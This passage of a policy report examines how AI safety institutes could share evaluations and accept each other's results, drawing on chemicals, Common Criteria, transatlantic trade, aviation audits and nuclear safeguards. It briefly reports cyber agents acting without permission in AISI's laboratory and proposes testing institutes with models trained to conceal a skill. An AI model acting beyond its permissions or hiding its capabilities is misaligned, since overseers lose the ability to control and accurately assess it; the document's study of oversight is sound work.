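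The study can't show whether anyone wanted a different arrangement. Canada may have preferred to specialise in languages, and Kenya may have agreed to leave the computing to Singapore. Reports also tend to describe the leads' work more fully, so "none recorded" may just mean that nobody wrote it down. Adan and colleagues state both limits and plan to interview participants about how they settled their roles.

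They also observe that the AI judges in the third exercise did worst in the languages of the participants who had the least control over them, but they do not claim that one caused the other. The second exercise gives a further reason for caution. Its AI judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, although Japan had helped lead the exercise and ran its own tests. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with disagreement rates above 5 per cent.

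### Direct access and a strand for every member

Adan and colleagues propose that every participant should get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand, including its measures and scoring. Participants should also be free to publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build. The strongest argument for this is that the 2024 error came to light because three institutes had run the same test. An institute that can rerun a test can also follow up on what it notices. For example, the Canadian team suspected that weak Farsi explained the smaller model's apparent safety, and it could have tried the same tasks on a more capable model.

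The computing power needed varies enormously with the test. The tests on fraud and leaks came to 2,808 tasks across two models and nine languages, which a small institute could manage. In the cyber tests, one full baseline run of 119 tasks, with ten attempts each on two models, could use up to 5.95 billion tokens. If all ten members ran it, they could use ten times as many, and most of the extra runs would only confirm what two or three had shown. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but no publicly documented computing power of its own.

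Giving each member a strand in every exercise would take much more work. The third exercise needed about 1,200 translated tasks to cover two subjects, fraud and leaks. Ten subjects at that scale would need about 6,000, along with ten scoring guides that the members would have to discuss. Rotating the strands would take less work, and with two per exercise, all ten members could lead one within five exercises. But the Network ran three exercises in about nine months and then, as far as anyone has found, published none for more than a year, so the promise of a turn means little unless the exercises resume.

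Security is a serious objection to adding institutes to joint tests of unreleased models, because each one brings more people and machines through which the weights, or a way around the safeguards, could leak. The objection doesn't apply to models whose weights are public, since a hostile government can download them as easily as Kenya can. Private test questions could also leak through an additional institute. Cyber agents have to be contained while they run, too. Agents have acted without permission even in AISI's laboratory, and a new institute would have less experience of preventing this.

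Members could therefore have direct access to public models now, with the leads or a shared fund paying for computing time. For a closed model, one or two institutes could have access and run the tests that others request. Kenya could then change the scoring guide for Kiswahili, request a repeat test, read the complete Kiswahili logs, and publish a separate opinion if it disagreed with the lead. It would still depend on the lead to carry out its requests, but this would be easier to see because any refusal would be on record.

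Part of this is already possible. Any member with enough hardware can repeat the second exercise without asking permission, because Singapore put the datasets in a public repository, its platform is open-source, and both models had public weights.

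## Accepting each other's test results

Joint tests show institutes how closely their scores agree. Mutual recognition is more demanding, because each country accepts another's test results or certificates without repeating the work. Governments that have tried this with chemicals, computer products, medicines and electrical goods have usually found it easier to agree on the tests than to trust the people who ran them.

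### From scope to suspension

Governments first decide which products, tests and results the agreement covers. The kind of result matters most. A country that accepts foreign test data still decides for itself whether the product is safe enough, but it gives up that decision if it accepts a foreign certificate.

Agreements to accept each other's test results set requirements for the testing bodies, such as trained staff, independence from the manufacturer, and records complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct a test. Many rely on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories. An AI institute would also need to keep full transcripts and the exact version of its test software, and to bar anyone with a financial interest in a developer from grading that developer's model.

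The next step is peer assessment, in which experts from other members inspect the testing body. They read its files, question its staff and watch a test in progress. In most industries they inspect the national authority that supervises the laboratories, since a country may have dozens of them. An AI institute usually runs its own tests, so the assessors would have to inspect the institute itself.

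Members accept each other's results only after that, and each member needs a domestic law or policy that lets its officials use the results. Most agreements make an exception for emergencies or national security.

Finally, members need a way to suspend a body that fails. A country with doubts gives its reasons in writing, and the body loses its status if it cannot answer them or correct the fault. Suspending a body for one kind of test is less drastic than expelling it, and easier to do when the body belongs to an ally. Members must also decide what happens to results the body has already issued, because others may have based decisions on them.

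### Data on chemicals

Safety testing for a new pesticide costs about 21.5 million euros. If regulators in different countries want slightly different methods, the manufacturer may have to repeat many of the tests. In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, adopted a binding decision to prevent this, known as Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data.

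The guidelines cover how to run each test, and the laboratory principles cover how to plan, record and store the work. The principles were a response to error and to fraud, including safety studies that American inspectors in the 1970s found had been faked by Industrial Bio-Test, a large contract laboratory. Since 1989 each member has had to run a programme that inspects its laboratories and audits individual studies, and inspectors from other countries periodically evaluate these programmes.

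Members accept each other's test data but decide for themselves how to act on it. Two regulators can read the same rat study and disagree about whether to allow a pesticide. This freedom probably made the system acceptable to governments that would never have let a foreign agency approve a pesticide for them.

The latest estimate, in OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), puts the net saving from the organisation's whole chemicals programme at more than 309 million euros a year. Nearly all of it comes from tests that companies do not have to repeat, and about two-thirds of the gross saving comes from pesticides. The OECD found that companies brought 11 new pesticides a year to an average of 3.5 world regions. Testing all 11 once costs 236.5 million euros. The OECD assumed that without the system each of the other 2.5 regions would refuse 35 per cent of the data:

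236.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 = 206.9 million euros saved

The refusal rate is the weak point in this calculation. It comes from industry surveys and describes a situation that has not existed for decades. If the true rate were half as high, the saving would be half as large, though the OECD considers its assumption conservative. The programme's stated cost of 8.4 million euros covers meetings and the secretariat but not the national inspectors who make the data trustworthy. The net saving was 75 per cent higher than in the 2010 report, partly because that report did not count biocides (products such as disinfectants). Excluding biocides, the increase is about 40 per cent.

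Despite these doubts, the saving is almost certainly large, because a few very expensive products are sold in many countries. Frontier models are similar in these respects.

The United States influenced the rules mainly through early drafting. It led the expert group that wrote the laboratory principles, and the group started from American regulations. The size of the members' markets then drew in other countries. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* stresses that non-members may join, and by 2019 Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa had joined fully. Joining lets an Indian laboratory sell its studies to companies that supply Europe and the United States, but in return India follows rules that other countries wrote.

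### Certificates for computer security

The Common Criteria are a set of standards for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. In 1998, the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to recognise one another's certificates, and a wider arrangement followed in May 2000. A laboratory tests the product, a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and the other members accept it. The testing company atsec (2012) explained that recognition spreads the cost of an evaluation over a worldwide market. Without recognition, the customer who demands a certificate has to pay for the whole evaluation.

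The standards define seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. Until 2014 members recognised certificates up to EAL4. Under the arrangement they ratified on 8 September 2014, they generally recognise certificates only up to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by the German certification body BSI. The main exception is for products tested against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed list of requirements that governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together for one type of product.

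Members narrowed the scope because they wanted comparable results. A manufacturer could largely choose which security claims the laboratory would test, so two firewalls with the same EAL4 certificate might have passed different tests. The higher levels also depended more on the judgement of individual testers. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records that all members agreed shared profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable. Members also wanted to limit costs and delays. The *Vision Statement* says that ordinary products should become more secure "without severely impacting price and timely availability". According to the consultancy Corsec's *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, the American certification body had already begun to abandon the higher levels, partly because such evaluations were slow and expensive.

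Two countries objected to the EAL2 limit in 2012. The CCRA Management Committee promised workshops to persuade them, and the limit went into the arrangement two years later. The committee's statement does not name the objectors or record who pushed for the limit. The outcome is consistent with US buying power, since the US government could change what its own agencies bought whatever other members thought. But European governments continued to recognize each other's certificates at higher levels. Since March 2026, a single EU scheme has replaced the separate national ones for new certificates, as atsec's *One year of EUCC* explains, and it covers levels well above EAL2.

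The arrangement has nevertheless kept growing. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 36 countries, of which 18 issue certificates and 18 only accept them. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) shows that all nine countries that joined between 2017 and 2025 did so as members that only accept certificates. One of them, Poland, later qualified to issue them. A country can therefore benefit without first building a laboratory, and a similar option for AI would suit most governments.

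China and Russia are not members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik* (Kallberg, 2012) lists the militarisation of cyberspace, a rigid framework and rapid changes in technology among the obstacles to making the Common Criteria a global standard. All three apply to AI testing too.

### The transatlantic agreement of 1998

The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States covered six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other), electrical safety, recreational boats, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices. Article 4 specifies that neither party has to accept the other's technical regulations. Instead, a European laboratory would test products against American rules for the American market, and an American laboratory would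 do the reverse for Europe.

Trade officials and exporters badly wanted the agreement. According to the trade magazine MD+DI, the US trade office claimed the agreement would save manufacturers up to 10 per cent of the cost of delivering exports to Europe. But regulators had to carry it out, and some had legal duties that the negotiators could not waive.

Recognition worked best in telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility. The US Federal Communications Commission was already preparing to let private bodies certify equipment in the United States, so relying on a competent European body was a small further step.

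The annex on electrical safety failed, and the EU suspended it about four years after the agreement took effect. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, allows only laboratories it has recognised to certify electrical equipment used at work, and it insisted on assessing each European laboratory itself. The EU thought designation by a European government should be enough. The bargain was also uneven. American exporters had little to gain because European rules already let manufacturers declare most electrical goods safe without an outside test.

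The two health annexes gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more time, through a three-year transition in which each side was to confirm that the other's inspectors were as good as its own. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1998), one annex covered inspection reports on medicine factories, and the other covered inspections of device makers and some product evaluations. For medicines, the FDA had to judge the authorities of 15 EU countries, each with its own staff and procedures. The transition ended without general recognition in either sector, and the medical device annex never fully took effect.

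Consumer groups thought the regulators were right to hold back. TACD, a forum of European and American consumer organisations, argued in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that weaker oversight would make it easier for companies to evade rules. It objected most strongly to the device annex, which handed public duties to private bodies in another country. It also warned that tying two regulatory systems together makes both harder to improve. An AI agreement could reduce that danger by letting a member adopt a stricter test at any time. The objection about accountability is harder to answer, because voters can complain to their own regulator about a missed danger but have no power over a foreign laboratory.

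The medicines annex eventually succeeded. In 2008, regulators traced deaths in the United States to a contaminated blood thinner made with ingredients from China, and the FDA wanted to send more of its inspectors to Asia. A 2012 law made it easier for the agency to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014, FDA staff observed European authorities auditing one another, and the two sides signed a revised annex in 2017. The FDA recognised eight European authorities that November and all 28 by July 2019, more than twenty years after the original annex was signed.

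Diplomats signed an agreement in 1998, but the FDA did not rely on European inspectors until it had watched them work and had a use for the time saved. Pressure from senior officials may have kept the issue on the agenda, but it did not give American inspectors a reason to believe a report from a factory in another country. Governments negotiating over AI would do well to include their testers in the talks early and ask them what evidence would persuade them to drop a repeat test.

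### One laboratory or two

A hypothetical example shows what countries save and risk by accepting each other's test results. Suppose ten countries want to know whether a new model can carry out a certain attack. A test costs 1 million euros and misses the ability 20 per cent of the time when the model has it.

If all ten countries test separately, they spend 10 million euros. On average, two miss the danger, but the other eight can warn them. If they all accept one laboratory's result, they spend 1 million. The average is still two, but there is now a 20 per cent chance that all ten miss the danger and an 80 per cent chance that none does. A shared mistake might not matter much for a faulty kettle, but it matters a great deal for a model that can attack computers anywhere, because no country is left to raise the alarm.

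Two laboratories would cost 2 million euros, still 8 million less than ten. If their errors were independent, both would miss the danger only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But laboratories that use the same prompts, software and AI judge tend to make the same mistakes. Let s be the share of cases in which the second laboratory simply reproduces the first one's result, and suppose its errors are independent in the rest. Then:

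chance that both miss = 0.2 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.2]

Suppose also that one new model in ten has the dangerous ability. The last column of the table shows the average damage a missed danger would have to cause for the second test to be worth its price.

| Share of results the second laboratory reproduces | Chance that both miss | Damage that justifies the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | €62.5 million |
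| 25% | 8% | €83 million |
| 50% | 12% | €125 million |
| 100% | 20% | No amount |

A serious cyberattack can cost far more than 125 million euros, so paying for two laboratories seems worthwhile even if half their results are alike. But the second laboratory adds no information if it always reproduces the first one's result.

Laboratories that share a method produce comparable results but also make similar errors. Governments can get some comparability and some independence if the first laboratory runs the common protocol and the second looks for the same danger in its own way. The number of institutes involved is a poor guide to independence. Britain and the United States both put their names to the assessment of Kimi K3, but the result on the simulated company network depended on a single British design, so both would have missed any weakness that design hid.

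The countries must also decide what to do when the laboratories disagree. If they act when either laboratory raises an alarm, they will have more false alarms. Two independent laboratories, each with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, would together wrongly flag nearly 10 per cent of safe models. If the countries act only when both laboratories agree, they would miss a real danger 36 per cent of the time, more often than with one laboratory. For severe dangers, one alarm should be enough to delay acceptance while the laboratories examine each other's transcripts.

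A two-laboratory rule also has drawbacks that the example leaves out. Giving a second institute access to an unreleased model increases the security risk. Few institutes can run demanding cyber tests, so the same two or three would do most of the testing, and any of their weaknesses would affect everyone.

Nobody knows how often tests for dangerous AI capabilities miss them. Peer assessors could estimate this by borrowing a practice from medical laboratories, which receive samples whose contents the sender already knows and have to report what they find. The assessors could train models to conceal a particular skill and ask each institute to look for it. If an institute found the skill in eight of ten models, its partners would have better evidence of how well it tests than they could get by visiting its offices.

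### Why models are harder than chemicals

Unlike a chemical, software changes after it is tested, and this was a problem for the Common Criteria long before frontier models existed. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US government's audit office, examined the American part of the scheme. Certification took so long that agencies often found only older versions of a product on the approved list, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006). The auditors also criticised the scheme for providing no evidence that certification improved security.

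Since June 2019, members of the Common Criteria arrangement have moved certificates from the main list to an archive after five years. For a frontier model, the limit would have to be a few months, and the developer would have to tell the accepting governments about any change that made a result out of date sooner. Without that duty, a government may rely on a report about a model that nobody uses any more.

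AI test methods also become outdated as models improve. Toxicologists can use the same rat test for decades because rats' responses to pesticides stay much the same, but the best result on AISI's simulated attack rose from three completions in ten attempts in April 2026 to seven in July. A test that the best models almost always complete can no longer show which of them is more dangerous. Members would therefore need to retire tests quickly and say whether a low score on a retired test still counts as evidence.

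AI evaluations also have no agreed pass mark yet, and a certificate needs one. The chemicals system avoids this problem because members exchange data and each country makes its own judgement. AI institutes could copy that part of the system almost unchanged. Britain might report that a model completed 17 of 32 steps under stated conditions, and Japan and Canada could both accept the result but draw different conclusions from it.

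A reassuring result from an AI test is less reliable than one from a toxicology study. If a competent laboratory gives rats a high dose of a chemical and finds no harm, another laboratory would usually find much the same, but a team that fails to get an AI model to produce an attack might be followed the next day by a more skilled team that succeeds. A government that recognises another country's AI test result is therefore trusting the testers' skill as well as their honesty.

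### Which results to recognise first

Institutes can accept each other's findings of danger more easily than findings of safety. If a transcript shows that a model broke into a test network, other institutes can read how it did so. One success is enough to prove the ability, once reviewers have ruled out a broken test environment and the possibility that the model had seen the answers in training. If the weights are public, other institutes can also repeat the crucial part of the test. The finding remains permanently true of the weights that were tested.

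A government that accepts such a finding needs a way to respond. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems can do once in use. Many countries might only be able to warn hospitals and power companies, or keep the model out of government systems.

Members could next recognize results from automatically scored tests on a fixed set of model weights. These tests fall within the Network's guidance, and a second institute can rerun them cheaply. Members would have to agree on how much a rerun score may differ from the original before they suspend recognition. They would also need to see the test method, so the American institute would have to share its method privately with foreign partners as long as it keeps its research unpublished.

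Governments should accept each other's findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability only after the institutes have passed tests of their own skill. Each finding should then be backed by two laboratories and expire after a short time. Governments should accept tests of safeguards on closed models last, because developers change those safeguards often and a report detailed enough for a foreign expert to check may explain how to get around them.

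Developers would have good reason to dislike this order. Industry liked the recognition of chemical data because it spared companies repeat tests, which a system that only circulated bad news would not do. As a limited concession, governments could agree that once two recognised institutes had tested a model for a given danger, other members would not ask for the same test again unless the model changed or new evidence appeared. This would save a company several rounds of testing while leaving each government free to investigate a different danger.

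### What Britain and Canada would need

Britain and Canada have taken a small step towards recognition. They plan to develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. That wording covers security practices, such as how a developer protects its model weights, so the two countries would need a further agreement to accept each other's evaluations.

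AISI has no regulatory powers, so the two governments would first have to choose which decision the results would inform. Government purchasing would be a sensible starting point, as it was for much of the work on the Common Criteria. A Canadian department choosing an AI system could accept a British test of how easily outsiders can hijack it, and a British department could accept a Canadian test in French.

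The institutes would then need a common report format that states the exact model version, the safeguards and tools in use, the level of access, the number of attempts and the margin of error. Each should be able to read the other's complete transcripts, if necessary through the intelligence channels the two countries already share. The institutes have so far agreed only to explore staff exchanges, but these could also serve as peer assessment, provided visiting staff may report faults to their own government. Both governments would also have to name someone with the authority to suspend recognition. Otherwise, an official who found a serious flaw would have no procedure for handling the resulting diplomatic problem.

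Most results would initially flow from Britain to Canada, because AISI has far more documented experience of running tests. Under the Common Criteria, certificates already flow the other way, since Canada issues them while Britain stopped in 2019 and now only accepts them. According to Common Criteria, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and that few British customers or developers wanted certificates. One-way recognition is workable as long as the accepting country keeps enough expertise to question the results it receives. To do this, Canada would need to reserve some computing time and staff to repeat a sample of British tests each year, and choose the sample without telling AISI in advance.

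## Checking that members comply

A government that relies on its partners' tests, or holds back a model because they have promised to do the same, needs to know whether they are keeping their word. Depending on the agreement, it may have to check that its partners' institutes test competently, that the partners get their developers to submit their models, and that nobody trains or uses an untested model in secret. Each check needs different evidence, and secret training is by far the hardest to detect.

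### What each check needs

Partners can judge an institute's competence mostly from its own work. They can read its transcripts, rerun some of its tests, and put it through the peer assessment that laboratories in other industries undergo. A failure may show only later, when a model the institute thought harmless turns out to be capable of an attack. Such a failure will usually be an honest mistake, so partners gain more by helping the institute than by punishing it.

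Checking whether companies submit their models for testing is mostly a matter of comparing a list of releases with a list of tests. Anyone can do this, because companies announce new models in order to sell them. If a country's developers released twelve frontier models in a year and its partners' institutes tested eight, the government has to explain the other four. AISI didn't need inspectors to find out that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without it. But the comparison misses models that a company uses only internally, and it doesn't show whether the company released the version it had submitted. If the weights are public, testers can check this with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. For a closed model, they have to trust the company or inspect its servers.

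If a model is trained in secret, inspectors have no released model to check. They would have to look for signs in chip purchases, electricity use, bank transfers, satellite images or reports from employees. They might not discover a breach until someone used the model, and perhaps not even then. The government may also be helping to hide the training, since a government that cheats in a race to develop AI gains most when the others do not notice.

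An agreement on common methods needs only the check on competence, while a limit on untested models needs all three checks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes monitoring that ranges from self-reporting by countries, as in the Paris climate agreement, to international bodies examining whether countries have adopted good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. Civil aviation has used the more intrusive kind for decades, backed by a powerful country.

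### How the United States came to rate other countries

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each country certifies its own airlines and pilots. Other countries must accept any certificate that meets the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. For decades, hardly anyone checked whether certificates met those standards.

On 25 January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, then began working out how to judge whether other governments supervised their airlines properly. In August 1992, it formally established a programme that rates a country's aviation authority, not its individual airlines. An FAA order describing the programme's origins mentions visits to 12 countries.

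The FAA decided in 1994 to publish the ratings. Two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had fallen short, according to a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). Since 2000 the FAA has used two ratings. Category 1 means a country meets ICAO's standards. Its airlines may apply to fly to the United States, or to carry passengers for American airlines that sell the seats under their own flight numbers. Category 2 means the country does not meet the standards, and its airlines cannot start either kind of service.

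The FAA downgraded India to Category 2 in January 2014. Centre for Aviation's *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India’s aviation safety oversight* called this a major embarrassment for one of the world's leading emerging markets. Indian airlines could not open new routes to the United States. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the effects could reach other markets, and advised aircraft manufacturers, leasing companies and insurers to consider what the downgrade meant for their contracts. India regained Category 1 in April 2015.

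### ICAO's audits

ICAO began voluntary, confidential assessments in 1996 and made regular audits compulsory for all its members from 1999. The American ratings had shown how many countries were ignoring the standards, and many governments probably preferred to have a UN agency assess them rather than the FAA.

The auditors work through a list of standard questions covering eight areas, including pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. A country's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, so 600 out of 800 gives a score of 75 per cent. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence that a country complies, they record a failing. They can check laws and written procedures from headquarters, but they have to visit the country to see whether officials follow them.

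ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of 68.67 per cent for 2022 to 2024. Countries scored lowest on resolving known safety problems (57.14 per cent), continuing surveillance (63.07) and having qualified technical staff (63.21). All three concern practice, so a country's score would be higher if auditors only read its laws. The same is likely true of AI, because a government can pass a testing law long before it has anyone able to run a test.

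Auditing every member is also slow. ICAO carried out almost 100 audits and follow-up checks in those three years, and postponed ten others at countries' request. Even if each check had covered a different country, ICAO would need nearly six years at that rate to reach all 193 members, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within months.

### How the two systems support each other

ICAO can publish a bad result but cannot stop an airline from flying to New York, as the FAA can. The FAA uses ICAO's findings to help choose which Category 1 countries to reassess. It considers a country for reassessment if ICAO has found it breaking the standards, if it has not acted on a plan to correct its failings, or if ICAO's information about it is more than two years old.

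The FAA gains legitimacy by judging a country against standards the country has already accepted. ICAO's standards are in turn backed by a penalty that its members never had to vote for. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) note in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that the EU and China have related policies, so a country that wants its airlines in the largest markets has to meet at least some of ICAO's standards.

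Countries also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, and France, Britain and Singapore offered courses. Since 2022 the FAA has been able to warn a country informally before starting a formal reassessment, and it gives a downgraded country a plan to correct its faults.

The FAA also changed what happens while a reassessment is under way. Once it notifies a country of a serious concern, that country's airlines cannot expand their American services, and the FAA stops accepting certain approvals from the country's aviation authority. The FAA said this would free it from "external pressures to delay safety oversight responsibilities", which suggests some governments had lobbied for time. An AI agreement could similarly suspend new recognition of an institute's results as soon as the institute's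 partners open an inquiry, so that it has no reason to prolong the inquiry.

### Whether the ratings improved compliance

By 2022, 90 per cent of the countries the FAA had rated were in Category 1. The FAA compares this with the two-thirds that originally fell short, and presents the change as broad evidence that the programme works.

The comparison overstates the effect because the list of countries has changed. The FAA assesses a new country only after one of its airlines applies for American business, and it removes countries that have been inactive for two years (four under the earlier rule). Suppose it rated 90 countries and 60 fell short. If 30 of those improved and 23 gave up and left the list, 60 of the remaining 67 would be in Category 1. The pass rate would rise from 33 to 90 per cent even though only half of the failing countries improved.

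A downgrade seems to cause economic harm. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* simulated the economic losses from Malaysia's 2019 downgrade and cited earlier findings that downgrades harm the aviation sector. Such losses give a country a reason to comply, but they don't show that it does. Malaysia was back in Category 1 on the list in FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), as was the Philippines, which had been in Category 2 when India was put there in 2014. Bangladesh was in Category 2 in both 2014 and 2025. A country may need more trained inspectors to comply, and losing access to a market does not provide them.

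Research on other agreements gives the approach some support. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and found that most treaties had not achieved their aims, except those on trade and finance. Trager and colleagues use this review to argue for tying AI rules to trade. But trade treaties may succeed because their members want to trade, so their success does not show that trade penalties would make countries follow safety rules. The review's more direct support is its finding that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to improve other kinds of treaty.

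The American ratings probably pushed some governments to fix their oversight, but ICAO's audits and European bans also put pressure on them, and nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

### Unequal treatment

The FAA's ratings mainly protect Americans, because they cover flights to and from the United States and flights that American airlines sell. They do nothing directly for someone flying within Bangladesh. The FAA has also admitted that leaving an inactive country in Category 2 for years can look like an unfair penalty. The EU's bans also caused resentment. The EU barred every Indonesian airline in 2007 and lifted the last of those bans only in 2018, and African airlines complained that its blacklist singled out their continent.

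ICAO audits the United States too, but countries that depend on the American market can hardly threaten to bar its airlines. They can still judge American decisions for themselves. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, China and the EU grounded it before the FAA did. AI institutes would need enough expertise of their own to reject a leading partner's judgment in this way.

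### How nuclear safeguards grew

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to help countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear power and check that countries did not use its help for military purposes. Its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

The Soviet Union was suspicious of inspections at first, but it wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States also wanted to stop them from spreading. In August 1967 the two countries presented identical drafts of a Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the next year. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and did not have to accept the same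 checks. Members also agreed to export nuclear material and equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. The two strongest states were able to use their diplomatic power to secure this agreement because they wanted the same restriction on everyone else.

Under the model inspection agreement of the early 1970s, inspectors compare a country's records with the material they find. They measure it, take samples, and leave seals and cameras so that they can see whether anyone has moved it. The central calculation is simple:

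missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 90. It should then hold 510. If inspectors measure 508, two kilograms are unaccounted for. That gap may be a measurement error, and it is well below the eight kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. But at a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, so the agency also needs its seals and cameras.

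### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting for years. Their earlier checks had been accurate but covered only what Iraq had declared. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away.

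According to Trager and colleagues, the agency began to consider intelligence from member governments while keeping its ability to judge independently whether that intelligence was true. To reassure those governments, it had staff sign confidentiality agreements, let only a few people see the material and punished leaks.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards agreement. It requires them to declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or within two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries have the protocol in force, but it remains voluntary, and Iran stopped applying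 it in 2021.

Better detection does not ensure that violators are penalized. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA see two suspicious sites. The agency referred the matter to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, all nuclear powers, can veto a penalty. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Why AI is harder to inspect

Model weights are harder for inspectors to track than the equipment Iraq had to move by truck. Someone with access to the weights can copy them to a drive or send them abroad, and because the original stays where it was, an inspector who counts it afterwards finds nothing missing. File size doesn't show what a model can do either, since two files of the same size can contain models with completely different abilities. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that developers can change or hide software quickly,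 which makes violations hard to detect.

The politics are also less favourable than they were for nuclear inspections. The nuclear powers could agree on inspections because they were mainly inspecting other countries. With AI, the countries that most need checking are the leading powers, and each would suspect the others' inspectors of looking for secrets. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Someone who inspects an AI training run might similarly learn how to repeat it.

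But training a frontier model takes a huge number of physical chips in one or more large data centres, and inspectors could count those chips even though they cannot count models. Counting chips would help them find a large training run before it finishes, but would do little once copies of the model exist. AI hardware may be easier to control than nuclear material. Belfield points out that many steps in the production of advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporters control.

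### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization, modelled on ICAO and on the bodies that deal with shipping and money laundering. It would certify each country's regulation of civilian AI, including its enforcement. National regulators would deal with the companies, so frontier developers would not have to open their systems to foreign inspectors. A smaller country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, which would cost less than setting up its own regulator.

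One possible set of standards would require licences for frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The example threshold for models is 10²⁴ operations in training, which is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk and a hundredth of the level in Illinois and South Korea. Regulators would be expected to adjust this threshold.

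Members would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries and could stop exporting advanced chips to them. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic version, in which each member chooses whether to impose these restrictions, and a strong version, in which a country must write them into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing a country that cheats normally takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. Under the strong version, the penalty is automatic, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it.

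*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the system and draw others in through trade. The full report acknowledges that if a key market left, others might follow, and the strong version of the system could shrink to the basic one or collapse. It also concedes that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods, and that some governments would probably withhold knowledge the organisation needed to set good standards.

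The import ban looks like the weakest part. Officials can see which country an aircraft came from when it lands, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used Kimi K3 to design a pump. Since the model's weights are public, the engineer could have run it in a certified country. Members might be able to ban online services from uncertified countries, but a ban on everything those services helped to make would be almost impossible to enforce.

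The United States is a bigger problem. In aviation, it could enforce the standards because it had a strong regulator and a market that others wanted to enter. In AI, it has the models that others want but no federal licensing system, so it would not meet the proposal's standards in 2026. Members would have to cut themselves off from most of the best models or write standards loose enough for the United States to meet. The system would work better if it began by certifying specific functions, such as whether a country's regulator can obtain a model for testing, and introduced trade penalties only once the leading countries could meet the standard.

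### An agency on the nuclear model

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would monitor companies and data centres as well as national rules. It would start with easy checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised and was following it. Later it could monitor data centres remotely and eventually send inspectors, who might examine randomly chosen chips to see if anyone had tampered with the monitoring.

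A separate Secure Chips Agreement would make the agency's checks enforceable, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the IAEA's. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country that failed the checks. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not stay at the frontier for long by relying on a stockpile. The restriction would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, and reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of their locations.

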